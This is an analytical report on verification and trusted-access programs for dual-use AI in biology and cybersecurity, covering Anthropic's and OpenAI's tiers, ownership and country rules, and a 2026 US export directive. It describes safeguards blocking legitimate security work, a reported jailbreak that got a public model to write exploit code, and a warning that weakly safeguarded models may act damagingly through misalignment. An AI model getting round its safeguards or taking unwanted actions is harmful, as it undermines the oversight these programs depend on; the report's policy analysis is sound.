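Verifying researchers takes staff, and the developers Carter and Butchello interviewed worried about the expense. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes giving most of the work to the researchers' employers. Universities, hospitals, government laboratories and companies already vet the people they hire, and many have committees that review hazardous experiments. The proposal has three parts and is modelled on the checks banks run on their customers.

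A researcher applies through her institution, which confirms her identity and role and vouches for the proposed use. The company or laboratory hosting the model keeps a list of institutions it trusts to do this, with stricter criteria for more dangerous models. The host also refuses anyone who is on a government sanctions list or has been convicted under laws against biological weapons. An institution can sponsor an outsider, such as an independent researcher, if it takes responsibility for overseeing them.

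Once a user has access, the host screens the model's outputs for resemblance to known pathogens and dangerous functions, and compares anything suspicious with the user's declared purpose. A reviewer would expect someone developing an influenza vaccine to produce sequences that look like influenza, and would let them continue. The same sequences from someone who had declared an interest in mitochondrial genomes would lead to a closer review.

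The host also watches for patterns over weeks or months, such as repeated flagged outputs or drift from the stated research, and people rather than software decide whether to suspend a user.

Feldman and colleagues rely on vouching because they doubt that output screening can work alone. Software that looks for similarity to known pathogens will miss a design that doesn't resemble them, and no current method reliably predicts whether an unfamiliar protein is dangerous. A host that can't judge the output has to decide whether to trust the user, and the user's employer knows them better than a software company does.

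But an employer can be careless. At a listed university, for example, an overworked administrator might sign whatever a department sends over. The host would receive a valid endorsement and couldn't see how the user was vetted. This also weakens the later checks, because they compare a user's behavior with a declared purpose that the university vouched for. An attacker who expects a careless review will declare vaccine research, and his suspicious outputs will then look like the influenza researcher's. Feldman and colleagues' claim that each part of the scheme adds security independently and makes up for weaknesses in the others is therefore only partly true here.

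An institution that repeatedly vouches for bad users may lose access for everyone who works there. Hosts could also share a list of excluded people and institutions, so that an offender couldn't move to another platform. This gives a university a strong reason to be careful, if it believes the threat. The threat is probably least credible against the institutions that endorse the most people, because cutting off a large university would punish thousands of honest scientists and the host might lose a major customer. It also depends on someone detecting the misuse and tracing it to the institution, and Feldman and colleagues admit that slow, careful misuse by an insider is hard to detect.

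A captured institution is worse than a careless one because the person approving the request is working with the attacker. That person may run a laboratory and sign their own students' applications, or the whole institution may be a front. Even an honest company has a conflict of interest, because it would be vouching for its own employees on projects it wants done. A host can make fronts harder to set up by requiring a biosafety committee, government-funded research and a record of compliance. Feldman and colleagues accept that a well-resourced state could still create a front that meets these requirements.

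Capture matters even more when the attacker wants many accounts. The proposal doesn't cap endorsements, so a listed institution could endorse five hundred invented researchers. The first account takes the attacker a lot of effort, but the rest take very little. A host could reduce the damage by limiting endorsements to a plausible number for the institution's size and by checking each person's ID. The ID check would stop invented researchers, but not real people the attacker had recruited.

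Feldman and colleagues cite the US Federal Select Agent Program, which controls access to certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, as an example of institutions doing this sort of work. It is a good precedent, but their voluntary scheme lacks one of its safeguards. Institutions in the program control access day to day, but the federal government also runs its own security risk assessments through the Department of Justice, so there is another check if a university is careless. Feldman and colleagues do suggest federal vetting of individuals for the riskiest AI models, but say this is probably the hardest option to put into practice.

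### Anthropic's program for life scientists

Anthropic runs this kind of control through its Life Sciences Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, researchers can apply through the program for advanced biology capabilities, including access to Mythos 5.2. IntuitionLabs described the program as invite-only when the previous version, Mythos 5.1, was current. Security teams apply through a separate Cyber Verification Program.

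Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are still the same underlying model, and Fable's safeguards block or limit its performance in risky areas. Anthropic's own test results indicate roughly how much an unverified scientist loses. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% with its safeguards on and Mythos scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The loss is tiny for science in general, but the average is a poor guide to the loss for someone who works mainly on toxins.

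Anthropic monitors even verified customers for misuse, and by default it keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to do so. It is preparing a system that would run this monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that is available, eligible cybersecurity customers with existing zero-data-retention agreements can keep those agreements for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic mentions no such exception for life scientists, some of whom will have unpublished drug designs to protect.

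Anthropic's page doesn't list the evidence an applicant must supply. According to the page, life sciences researchers can apply, but access goes to vetted organizations, so it is unclear whether a scientist without an organization could qualify.

OpenAI says it is deliberately conservative and acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for researchers doing beneficial work. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted version of its services to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. Before granting access, OpenAI considers factors including an institution's biosafety and security controls.

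### Researchers without a famous institution

A rule that favors institutions with contracts, committees and security staff will mostly admit those that can afford them. Carter and Butchello say that measures of legitimacy are often biased toward well-resourced, established institutions and against newer, poorer or less conventional ones, particularly in the Global South. A scientist at a two-year-old institute in a poor country may do excellent work on a local outbreak and still have few publications, an unfamiliar email address and no biosafety certificate that a Californian company would recognize. Denying her access would be unfair to her and may also deprive her country of a vaccine it needs.

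One reply is that hosting a tool behind an API lets more people use it than releasing its weights would, even if users must pass a check first. Free weights are of little use to someone who lacks the computers to run them or the expertise to set them up, whereas an API supplies the computing and can be much simpler to use. This reply is persuasive for tools at levels 1 and 2, which anyone may use through an API, but at levels 3 and 4 scientists still have to prove that they are legitimate before they benefit.

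Price is a separate barrier, and an easier one to lower. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 seats for scientists around the world, with standard subscriptions free for a year and larger ones at $15 a month. This will help people who couldn't afford Claude, but not those whose requests the public model passes to a weaker one, because the subscription doesn't serve as a credential.

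Other proposals would relax the evidence required. Wybitul wants providers to work with regional authorities and offer manual approval to people who face structural barriers. Carter and Butchello would accept a reasonable explanation from a researcher who can't meet the usual criteria, and one of their interviewees wanted a human reviewer rather than automated checks. But Wybitul argues that a system shouldn't trust a user's explanation. A reviewer can check it, for instance by phoning a collaborator or looking up an outbreak the researcher mentions. That takes time, and a small developer with no budget for reviewers may find it easier to refuse access.

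Feldman and colleagues propose that established institutions sponsor people the rules miss. They also argue that the loss is small, because an AI-designed protein usually needs laboratory work before it has any practical effect, and laboratory work usually requires an affiliation or a collaborator. That argument is fair for a hobbyist but poor for the scientist at the new institute, who has a laboratory that isn't on the host's list. She would have to find a sponsor willing to risk its own access for her. The proposal also treats an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk, so a lack of contacts at a well-known university could both keep her from getting access and make her look riskier.

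Some scientists with valid credentials may not want to show them. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that researchers may hesitate to identify themselves for fear that their interests will make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Others warned that international users could find it difficult to take part in a platform run by the US government. Wybitul recommends monitoring tools that protect privacy, but worried scientists would have to trust the company that operates those tools.

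## How trusted-access tiers for cybersecurity work

Anthropic vets both security teams and life scientists, but it publishes far more about how it vets security teams. It tells these teams in advance what evidence they need, how many of their staff may use the model and roughly how long a decision takes.

The dual-use problem is at least as difficult in cybersecurity as in biology. Defenders and attackers both search software for vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an outsider steal data or take control of a system, though defenders do it to repair them. To show that a flaw is serious, a defender often has to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it, and a criminal could use the same program unchanged. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone who wants to patch the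 code or someone who wants to break into another person's system.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos differ only in their safeguards. The main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that detect possible misuse and determine which of Fable's requests go to a weaker model. The user sees a notice when this happens. For approved security teams using Mythos, Anthropic relaxes the cyber classifiers but leaves the biology ones in place.

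When it launched the pair in June 2026, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of Fable sessions involved a handover of this kind. That average includes everyone who uses Claude for something other than security. The cyber classifiers cover offensive work broadly, including scouting a target and moving between machines inside a network, and in Anthropic's tests they kept Fable from making any progress on such tasks. An unverified penetration tester, who attacks systems with their owners' permission, therefore gets almost no help with the central part of the job, whereas an unverified scientist loses very little on a general science benchmark.

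The split is useful only if the public version's safeguards hold, because an attacker who can get around them doesn't need to apply for trusted access. In Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses, over 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak (a trick that works on many different requests). The UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief first attempt. Anthropic thinks ruling out such jailbreaks is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

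Customers can't pay to avoid the safeguards. At launch both versions cost the same, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

Fable used to be the only public model with strict cyber classifiers. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 now also have safeguards that "block most cyber work", according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

### From invited partners to open applications

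Anthropic chose the first Mythos users by hand. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on April 7 that an early version, Claude Mythos Preview, would go to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The model had already found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic wanted the people responsible for the most widely used software to fix it before attackers had a comparable model.

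A company can draw up an invitation list quickly and without publishing any criteria, but the list will leave out defenders the company has never heard of. Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing on June 2 (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Mythos 5 replaced the preview a week later, though Anthropic soon had to suspend both Mythos 5 and Fable temporarily.

Teams outside Glasswing could apply to the original Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed safeguards only on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic blocked two categories of requests on those models, according to its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*. Applicants could unlock "high risk dual use", such as exploiting vulnerabilities, but not prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware.

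In August, Anthropic began offering some of Mythos's abilities to people it hadn't vetted. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that the greatest risk comes from letting people prompt the model directly. A customer who receives only a list of suggested patches can't direct the model to write an exploit. Anthropic therefore added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, its tool for scanning a company's own code, and began working with security vendors to build the model into their products.

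On October 6, Anthropic replaced both programs with a new version of the Cyber Verification Program that also takes applications for Mythos. Glasswing's members are moving into the new program's top tier.

### The three tiers

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets these terms:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that reported vulnerabilities are real | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits and other offensive tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
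| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Every tier includes the newest Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but the tiers differ in what the models will help with. If someone reports a flaw in an online shop's checkout page, a team with Defense Access can use Mythos to confirm that the flaw is real. A team that wants a full exploit to use in an authorized attack on the shop needs Red Team Access.

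Running a power grid or a bank doesn't by itself qualify an organization for Specialized Access, the top tier. Anthropic says Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure. Applicants for Specialized Access must show they are authorized to test critical infrastructure and list the tasks they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government, which it doesn't mention doing for the other two tiers.

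The program bans some uses for all participants: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, and election interference. It also bans any request with stated malicious intent, though this rule will not catch people who keep their intent to themselves.

Members must also let Anthropic retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) pointed out that this rule, which Anthropic introduced for all Mythos-class models in June, overrode contracts that had promised customers zero retention. Anthropic has since relaxed the rule, so an organization with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can now use the program for internal work without retention. Others may eventually be able to use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system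 Anthropic unveiled in September for monitoring data on the customer's own infrastructure (Kovacs, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, 2026).

Data retention is a bigger concession for a security team than for most customers because its conversations with the model may amount to a list of its own unfixed weaknesses. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) raises this concern for German-speaking companies. But Anthropic can't detect an attack spread over many innocent-looking requests if it deletes each one immediately.

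### A small testing firm applies

A hypothetical six-person firm tests the networks of regional businesses. It is three years old, and nobody there has received public credit for finding a vulnerability. The firm wants the model to help write exploits, so it needs Red Team Access.

The firm has a Team subscription, which qualifies only for Defense Access, so it opens an API account, though an Enterprise plan would also work. An administrator must apply from the account the firm will use, because approval doesn't carry over to its other accounts. The administrator also goes through Anthropic's usual business and ID checks.

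The firm then has to attest to its own security. Its staff must use company accounts on devices the firm controls, and log in with phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, such as a hardware key, which an employee can't type into a fake website as they could a password or a texted code. The firm must also restrict what its machines can connect to and run background checks on its people. For a business this small, this could easily take more effort than the paperwork.

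A better-known testing firm could prove itself with a single item, such as an accreditation from the industry body CREST or a recent credit in the CVE system, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such proof needs all of the following:

- proof that it registered as a business at least a year ago
- a public description of the testing it offers
- two or more testers who hold certifications in offensive security
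- a redacted record of client work from the past year, which can be a statement of work, a test report or a reference

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a certification directory, and says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. It accepts the applicant's own website as a description of the firm's services. Certifications are probably the strongest evidence on the list, since they belong to particular people and the issuer can confirm them. A redacted report is weaker, because a forger could black out the details a reviewer might want to verify. The one-year rule excludes companies newly set up for the application.

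Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but says high demand is slowing these reviews. If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it can use that in the meantime. If Anthropic rejects the application, the firm can reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence.

Even after approval, the firm can't use the model to test its clients' systems, because the program by default covers only work on a member's own code, products and systems. It first has to register a "managed service", in which its staff operate the model and clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. This second application names a security contact and a company officer who signs off on the service, and it takes about another week. The firm can submit it as soon as it holds any tier. If it waits for Red Team Access first, the target times for the two applications add up to three weeks, and Anthropic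 admits it is missing the first target.

### Stolen keys, shared accounts and resale

An attacker who can't pass the application may look for somebody who has. Several of the program's rules govern access after Anthropic grants it.

API keys are easy to steal, partly because programmers sometimes leave them in files that other people can read. Until December 15, 2026, Defense Access permits only keys that expire within seven days, and after that date it permits none. The upper two tiers already require customers to turn keys off in Claude Console, although the application instructions for those tiers still ask firms to attest that they replace keys every seven days. A thief could still do a lot of harm with a key before it expires. Anthropic recommends a replacement called Workload Identity Federation, in which the customer's software proves where it is running and receives a temporary credential.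 An intruder who controls one of the firm's machines might still be able to obtain those credentials, so the rules about devices and network connections also matter.

The caps of 75 and 25 users limit how widely an organization can share its access. An approved firm can add only members of the team it named in its application, and every account administrator takes up a seat. If the firm goes over its limit, all its workspaces lose the relaxed safeguards until it is back under. The cap doesn't constrain the six-person firm, but the named-team rule stops it from renting out its spare seats. The system counts accounts, however, so two people who share a login take up only one seat. Phishing-resistant login makes sharing harder to do remotely, but colleagues in the same office can still pass a hardware key between them.

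Defense Access has no such cap, and on a Team plan it covers every user automatically. This seems reasonable, since the model will do less for these users.

Separate workspaces guard against accidental access as well as fraud. Suppose a software company uses one API account for both its security team and its website's chatbot. If the relaxed safeguards applied to the whole account, any visitor to the site could take advantage of them. Customers therefore can't assign the program to the default workspace and must keep the chatbot's traffic in a workspace without it.

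Anyone who wants to sell the less restricted abilities needs separate approval for each service or product. Anthropic accepts applications for defensive products that give customers a fixed kind of result, but not yet for products that let customers prompt the model. It treats serving customers without approval as grounds for removal. This rule is easiest to enforce against a company that advertises its service. It is harder to enforce against a tester who runs a few requests for a friend, because those requests will look much like the tester's normal work.

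The rules also differ in how much they depend on the customer's honesty. Anthropic's software checks the key settings and seat numbers and keeps a workspace inactive until the workspace complies. Anthropic asks only for the customer's attestation on background checks and device control.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its own program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, two months before Glasswing. In April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, while only about 40 organizations were getting Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves", and preferred objective criteria, such as identity verification, that it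 could increasingly automate.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) demonstrated the levels of access with a publicly known vulnerability. When a user asked for a working exploit, the standard GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a tool for spotting affected versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but still wouldn't run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, agreed to do so.

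In August OpenAI reorganized access into two tiers under the name Daybreak. At the time, Daybreak Blue gave approved users its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the system-level filters that screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) tested both models on requests for advanced work such as bypassing logins and chaining exploits. The general model completed 1.5% of the requests with its filters on and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

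Removing the filters hardly mattered on that test because the general model had learned to refuse such requests even without them. Approval can therefore leave a customer with nearly the same refusals as before. OpenAI wrote the test around the most sensitive requests, so Blue may still be useful for ordinary defensive work. Even GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had made for vetted specialists, completed only 57.3% of the test, and security researchers had complained about the model.

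Under OpenAI's current rules, individuals can apply only for Blue, which keeps the standard safeguards on the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. An independent researcher with Blue access therefore gets fewer refusals only on older models. The same researcher could apply to Anthropic for Defense Access and use Mythos 5.2. OpenAI had the more open program in April, but Anthropic's is now more open to individuals who want the newest models.

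OpenAI's controls after approval resemble Anthropic's, with a few differences. Daybreak is off until an administrator enables it for particular people or projects. In the Codex app, users then switch it on for each request. Since September, OpenAI has required individual members to use hardware security keys. Its most restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a separate approval and accepts API requests only from approved network addresses. A thief who copied an API key would therefore also have to send requests from inside the customer's network.

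Members may not resell Daybreak, pass other people's requests through it or build it into a product for customers. Companies that want to use it to serve customers go through a separate partner program. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) named Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the companies that could build the models into their products and services.

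### The complaint from honest defenders

In November 2026, an engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for easy security improvements in a product he was working on. Claude Code found one flaw, which took one line to fix, before its safeguards stopped the work. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), he objected to having to wait days, hand over a passport and give up any right to zero data retention to get an exemption for protecting his own service. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in the EU.

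The post drew more than 500 points on the discussion site Hacker News, according to KIberblick. It is one man's account, and he doesn't name the Claude model involved. Anthropic's usage policy allows people to test systems they own, and the company says nobody needs the verification program to review code or patch known issues. As KIberblick observed, the problem is the filter, which can't determine who owns the code.

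Mistakes of this kind are common enough that Anthropic warns users about them. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the German IT security blogger van de Meer reproduced the notice he received when his session switched from Opus 5.5 to an older model. In it, Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards can flag work unrelated to cybersecurity. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger them without typing anything suspicious. Van de Meer applied to the program and wrote that he completed the whole process the same day, under the simpler rules in place before the October revision.

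Members can still be blocked after they are approved. In a September email, Anthropic (2026) told one member to check that he was using the approved account and that his work fell within the approved scope, and then to report the block through a special form.

In its defence, Anthropic says it accepted safeguards that were too broad so that it could release Fable sooner, and that it would narrow them later. Most customers benefited, because they got a better model earlier and seldom triggered a classifier. The safeguards mainly hindered security workers. Forrester predicted that the first document many security teams would share about Fable would be a list of prompts for getting around its fallbacks. If so, slow approvals give honest people a reason to practise jailbreaking, and make it harder for Anthropic to tell them from attackers.

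A two-day wait is tolerable for a developer tidying up an old product, but not for one whose systems are exposed to a flaw that became public that morning. Axios reported that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows vulnerability that was already public. A defender who wants to know whether such an exploit would work against his own servers can't sensibly wait two weeks for Red Team Access, so it is more practical to apply before an emergency.

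The engineer also argued that criminals don't apply for access, because they can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. His own experience supports this, since GLM 5.3 confirmed the flaw and helped him repair it. For flaws that an open model can find, Anthropic's checks delay only the people who obey them. The checks make more sense for flaws that only the strongest closed models can find, and only until open models catch up.

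Glasswing partners used their head start to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. The figure comes from Anthropic's survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher. It counts flaws found, whether or not anyone has repaired them, and attackers can still find the unrepaired ones. The result is a good argument for giving defenders early access, but a weaker one for making developers prove their identity before they can test their own products. Claude Security, which uses Mythos to scan code without letting users prompt the model, would avoid much of that conflict, but Anthropic has offered it only to customers on its Enterprise plan.

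### Misuse by approved users

Vetting is bound to let some of the wrong people through. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that its questions about identity and professional use are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that OpenAI also relies on other safeguards. It is hard to judge from Anthropic's and OpenAI's program rules how often approved users have abused their access, because neither set of rules includes a count of removed members.

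One weakness in the rules is that OpenAI and Anthropic both examine the tester more closely than the target. A qualified penetration tester could direct the model at a company that never hired him, and his requests might look the same as those for his authorized work. OpenAI forbids work on systems that the user neither owns nor has explicit permission to test. Anthropic requires in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Both companies depend mainly on the customer's word and on noticing afterwards if it was false.

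OpenAI also warns that a model with fewer safeguards may, through misalignment, take damaging actions its user never wanted. Honest testers with excellent credentials face this risk as much as anyone else. OpenAI advises customers to run these models in an isolated environment, away from sensitive production systems and the open internet, and to review what the model does before it acts outside that environment.

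## Restrictions by country, ownership and nationality

The cyber and biology programs give vetted customers more access than the public gets. Other rules bar customers entirely, however good their reason for wanting a model, because of the country they are in or the company that owns them. For eighteen days in June 2026, a US government order also barred people because of their citizenship.

Each kind of rule depends on a different fact. A German engineer in Munich whose employer belongs to a Shanghai company would pass a location rule, because Anthropic sells Claude in Germany, but fail an ownership rule. If a Bavarian family bought the firm, she would pass both, but the June order would still have shut her out because she isn't American.

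### What an internet address and a payment card show

In 2025 Anthropic told consumers that Claude.ai was only for people physically located in a supported region, and that people elsewhere might not find the app in their phone's app store. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also limit API customers and their users to a list of supported countries, and forbid customers from providing access to people or places barred by US export law or sanctions. A company that builds a chatbot on Claude therefore has to keep barred users from using it.

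The internet address a request comes from is the easiest evidence of location to collect. Commercial databases match addresses to countries, usually correctly, but an address shows only where the traffic joined the open internet. A virtual private network (VPN) relays a person's traffic through a computer somewhere else, so the seller sees that computer's address. Many honest people use VPNs for work, which makes VPN use a poor reason to close an account.

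API traffic is harder to trace to a country because requests usually come from a customer's server rather than its staff's computers. A Shenzhen company that rents a server in Frankfurt will look German. Conversely, an Irish programmer working from a Beijing hotel looks like a barred customer, and a rule based on physical location does bar her while she is there.

A payment card identifies the bank that issued it, and so usually the country where the customer holds an account. It is better evidence than an IP address because getting a foreign bank account takes more effort than installing a VPN. But the card identifies only the payer, who may not be the person using the model. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company will have a genuine Singaporean card, which doesn't reveal the parent company. An unauthorised reseller pays with its own card and passes the access on, so neither its card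 nor its server's address identifies the end user.

A seller can compare these signals. If the card, address and sign-up details all point to Ireland, the customer is probably in Ireland. If they disagree, the seller can ask for an ID. But the seller can't learn from these signals who owns the customer, even if they all agree.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 4, 2025), Anthropic announced a change to its terms because companies from barred countries were still using its services, for instance through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The new rule excludes any organization controlled through its ownership from a country where Anthropic doesn't sell, wherever the organization operates. That includes any entity more than 50% owned, "directly or indirectly", by companies headquartered in such countries.

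Anthropic named only China as an example. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* named three more countries and cited a Financial Times report that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected. The rule also covers companies that reach Claude through a cloud provider. Anthropic has less information about those companies, since it doesn't see what customers send on Amazon Bedrock.

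A shareholder list shows direct stakes, but indirect stakes have to be calculated, and the choice of method can decide whether a firm is barred. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the Commercial Terms give a method. The terms refer customers to a separate policy on supported regions.

Suppose the Shanghai company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, and the holding company owns 60% of the Munich firm. One method multiplies the stakes along the chain:

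0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36

Multiplying the two 60% stakes gives the Shanghai company 36% of the Munich firm, which is under the limit. The other method is based on control. The Shanghai company holds a majority of the votes in the Singapore company, which holds a majority in the Munich firm. The Singapore company's whole 60% stake in the Munich firm therefore counts as the Shanghai company's, and the Munich firm is barred.

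Multiplying ownership stakes shows who would receive the profits, but it is a bad guide to control because the figure shrinks with every layer. If the Shanghai company added two more holding companies to the chain, each with a 60% stake in the next, its multiplied share would fall to about 13%, but it could still choose every board in the chain.

The broader sentence in Anthropic's rule probably bars the Munich firm. It covers firms whose ownership subjects them to control from an unsupported country, and it "includes" the 50% test as only one way to meet that condition. The Munich firm is under Shanghai's control however its ownership is calculated. A seller that used only the 50% test, and calculated ownership by multiplying the percentages, would let the firm in.

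Other structures are less clear. If three unrelated Chinese companies each own 20% of a Dublin start-up, none of them controls it alone, but the rule's use of the plural "companies" suggests adding their stakes, which total 60%. A joint venture split exactly in half has no owner with *more than* 50%, so it passes the percentage test but might fail the control test. The 50% test also doesn't cover a Singapore company wholly owned by a Chinese citizen who lives there, because it counts only stakes held by companies. Whether that business is subject to control "from" China depends on facts about the owner that aren't in a shareholder list.

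US export controls often depend instead on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs those controls, used this test in chip guidance dated May 31 (BIS, 2026). In the Munich case, the test requires no ownership arithmetic because the ultimate parent is in Shanghai. It seems to work less well for the Dublin start-up, which has three large shareholders and no parent, and would presumably count as Irish. In September 2025, BIS also issued a rule extending its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, but it suspended the rule from November 10, 2025 until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

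All these tests require an ownership chart, which is not on Anthropic's list of business documents. The Commercial Terms do oblige customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and use of the services, so Anthropic can ask for a chart if it suspects something. The Munich firm might answer truthfully and lose its access, but a firm determined to keep its access could hide its owner behind a shell company.

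### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable, the public version, that got past its cyber safeguards. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of the Amazon report.

Anthropic received an export control directive on June 12, 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The directive gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

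Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, including Americans, but left its other models running, among them Claude Opus 4.8. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known case of the US using export controls on national security grounds against a particular frontier model.

Anthropic complied but disputed the reason. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It argued that if this were enough to recall a model, no company could release one. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

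The administration said Amazon had raised a concern and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentioned another possible reason, a worry that a group linked to China would use the jailbreak to access Mythos's abilities, but its sources for this are anonymous.

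Two weeks later, in a letter dated June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick first relaxed the restrictions. He exempted organizations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, and kept the right to change the list at any time. The letter left the restrictions on Fable in place, so for a few days the more dangerous version was back in use while the public version remained unavailable. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) put the number of organizations at around 100. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that they were US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, and that it was unclear at the time which ones the government had chosen.

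On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In his letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

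Anthropic had also retrained the classifier that screens Fable's cyber requests. Its post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the new version blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The post doesn't mention a new way to check nationality. The government ended its rule about foreigners in return for changes that apply to all users, and Fable became available worldwide again.

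### Why Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality

Anthropic said it shut down access for everyone because the order took effect at once and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It was contesting the order when it first announced the shutdown, and cutting off everyone made the order's disruption very visible. Still, it is hard to see how Anthropic could have sorted users by nationality that Friday evening.

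Anthropic's ordinary checks didn't collect users' citizenship. Few users had shown the company an ID by then, and some of those may have used a driver's license, which US states also issue to noncitizen residents. A passport is better evidence, but it can't rule out a second citizenship, so a dual French and American citizen who had shown a French passport would have looked foreign.

Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Checking all their passports at $2 each, the list price Wybitul cited, would have cost $200 million for every hundred million people, not counting the work of dealing with blurred photographs. Such checks also cover only people who have an account with Anthropic.

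Many users don't have their own account with Anthropic. For example, a software firm in Ohio might employ two Indian engineers on work visas and build Claude into a hospital scheduling tool used by nurses of a dozen nationalities. Every request would reach Anthropic with the same API key. To comply with a nationality restriction, Anthropic would have to rely on the firm to know the citizenship of everyone using Claude through that key. The firm may know the citizenship of its own staff, but it almost certainly doesn't know that of the nurses.

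Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for this problem. Under the "deemed export" principle, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. The firm warned that a company's duties might therefore cover every internal tool, automated agent or other software that sends requests to the model for a foreign employee. It also told clients to check whether any of their systems would automatically switch to a restricted model when the provider released one.

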